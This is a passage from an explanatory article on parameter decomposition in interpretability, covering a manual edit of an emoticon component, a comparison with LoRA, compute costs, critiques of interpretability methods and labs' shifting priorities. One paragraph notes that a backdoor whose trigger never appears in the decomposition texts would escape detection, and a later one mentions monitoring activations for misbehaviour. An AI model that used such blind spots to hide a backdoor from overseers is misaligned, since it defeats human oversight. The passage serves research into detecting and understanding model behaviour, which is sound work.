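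Nobody has explained the role of all 150 parts in the "her" prediction. The lines between them in the diagram show gradients for a single text, so a reader cannot use them to calculate what the model would do with another text.

### Changing one part by hand

Each part reads one direction and writes another, so one can change what it writes without changing when it is active. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part that was active almost only on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text.

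The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a low-rank addition to a weight matrix on examples. With ten examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but more in other text. With 947 examples, it did better in both. But LoRA also relied on the decomposition, because the researchers had used the part itself to find LoRA's examples. However, they chose emoticons because the model had parts devoted to them, and few behaviours are likely to be so neatly separated.

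### Cost, data and whether the parts are real

The model is tiny by current standards, but the method still takes a lot of computation. Based on the published dimensions, the helper network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training it on 13 billion tokens takes roughly twice as much computation as training the original model on 52 billion, not counting the repeated runs with parts removed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for texts relevant to a particular question, which might take much less computation.

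The parts also depend on the texts used for the decomposition. In the example with parts A and B, the SVD factors would have been the right answer for some other inputs. A more worrying case is a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in those texts. The weights that implement the backdoor would never count as important, and nothing in the training would separate them from the other unused weights.

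In one toy model, the stochastic method split a matrix into too many parts when the penalty on importance was high. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this happened largely because their code allowed slightly negative values of m. An analyst who did not know the right answer could have mistaken the extra parts for real structure.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite findings that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. For parameter decomposition, one could split an untrained copy of the model and see whether its parts seem equally meaningful. The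 hand edit and the removal experiments are better evidence than readable labels, because they change the model's behaviour in ways one would expect from the labels.

Feed-forward layers may also not need learned parts, because each neuron, or hidden unit, already reads one direction and writes another. Researchers turned to learned parts because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they attributed to superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they misread the evidence. He estimates from preliminary checks that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons are active on few inputs and that short descriptions can predict which ones. Both works come from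 Goodfire, the company that developed the stochastic and adversarial methods. If they are right, parameter decomposition will be most useful for attention, which has no such neurons.

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to split models into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations for misbehaviour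 and tracing its causes. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) made the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading activations, more reliable, mainly by leaving noisy contexts out of the average.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and investigators need to find out why models have misbehaved. Parameter decomposition could still work despite these reasons. But so far it has explained two routes through a four-layer model and left most of the other parts involved in the same prediction unexplained, so an investigator who needs an answer this month can't wait for it.
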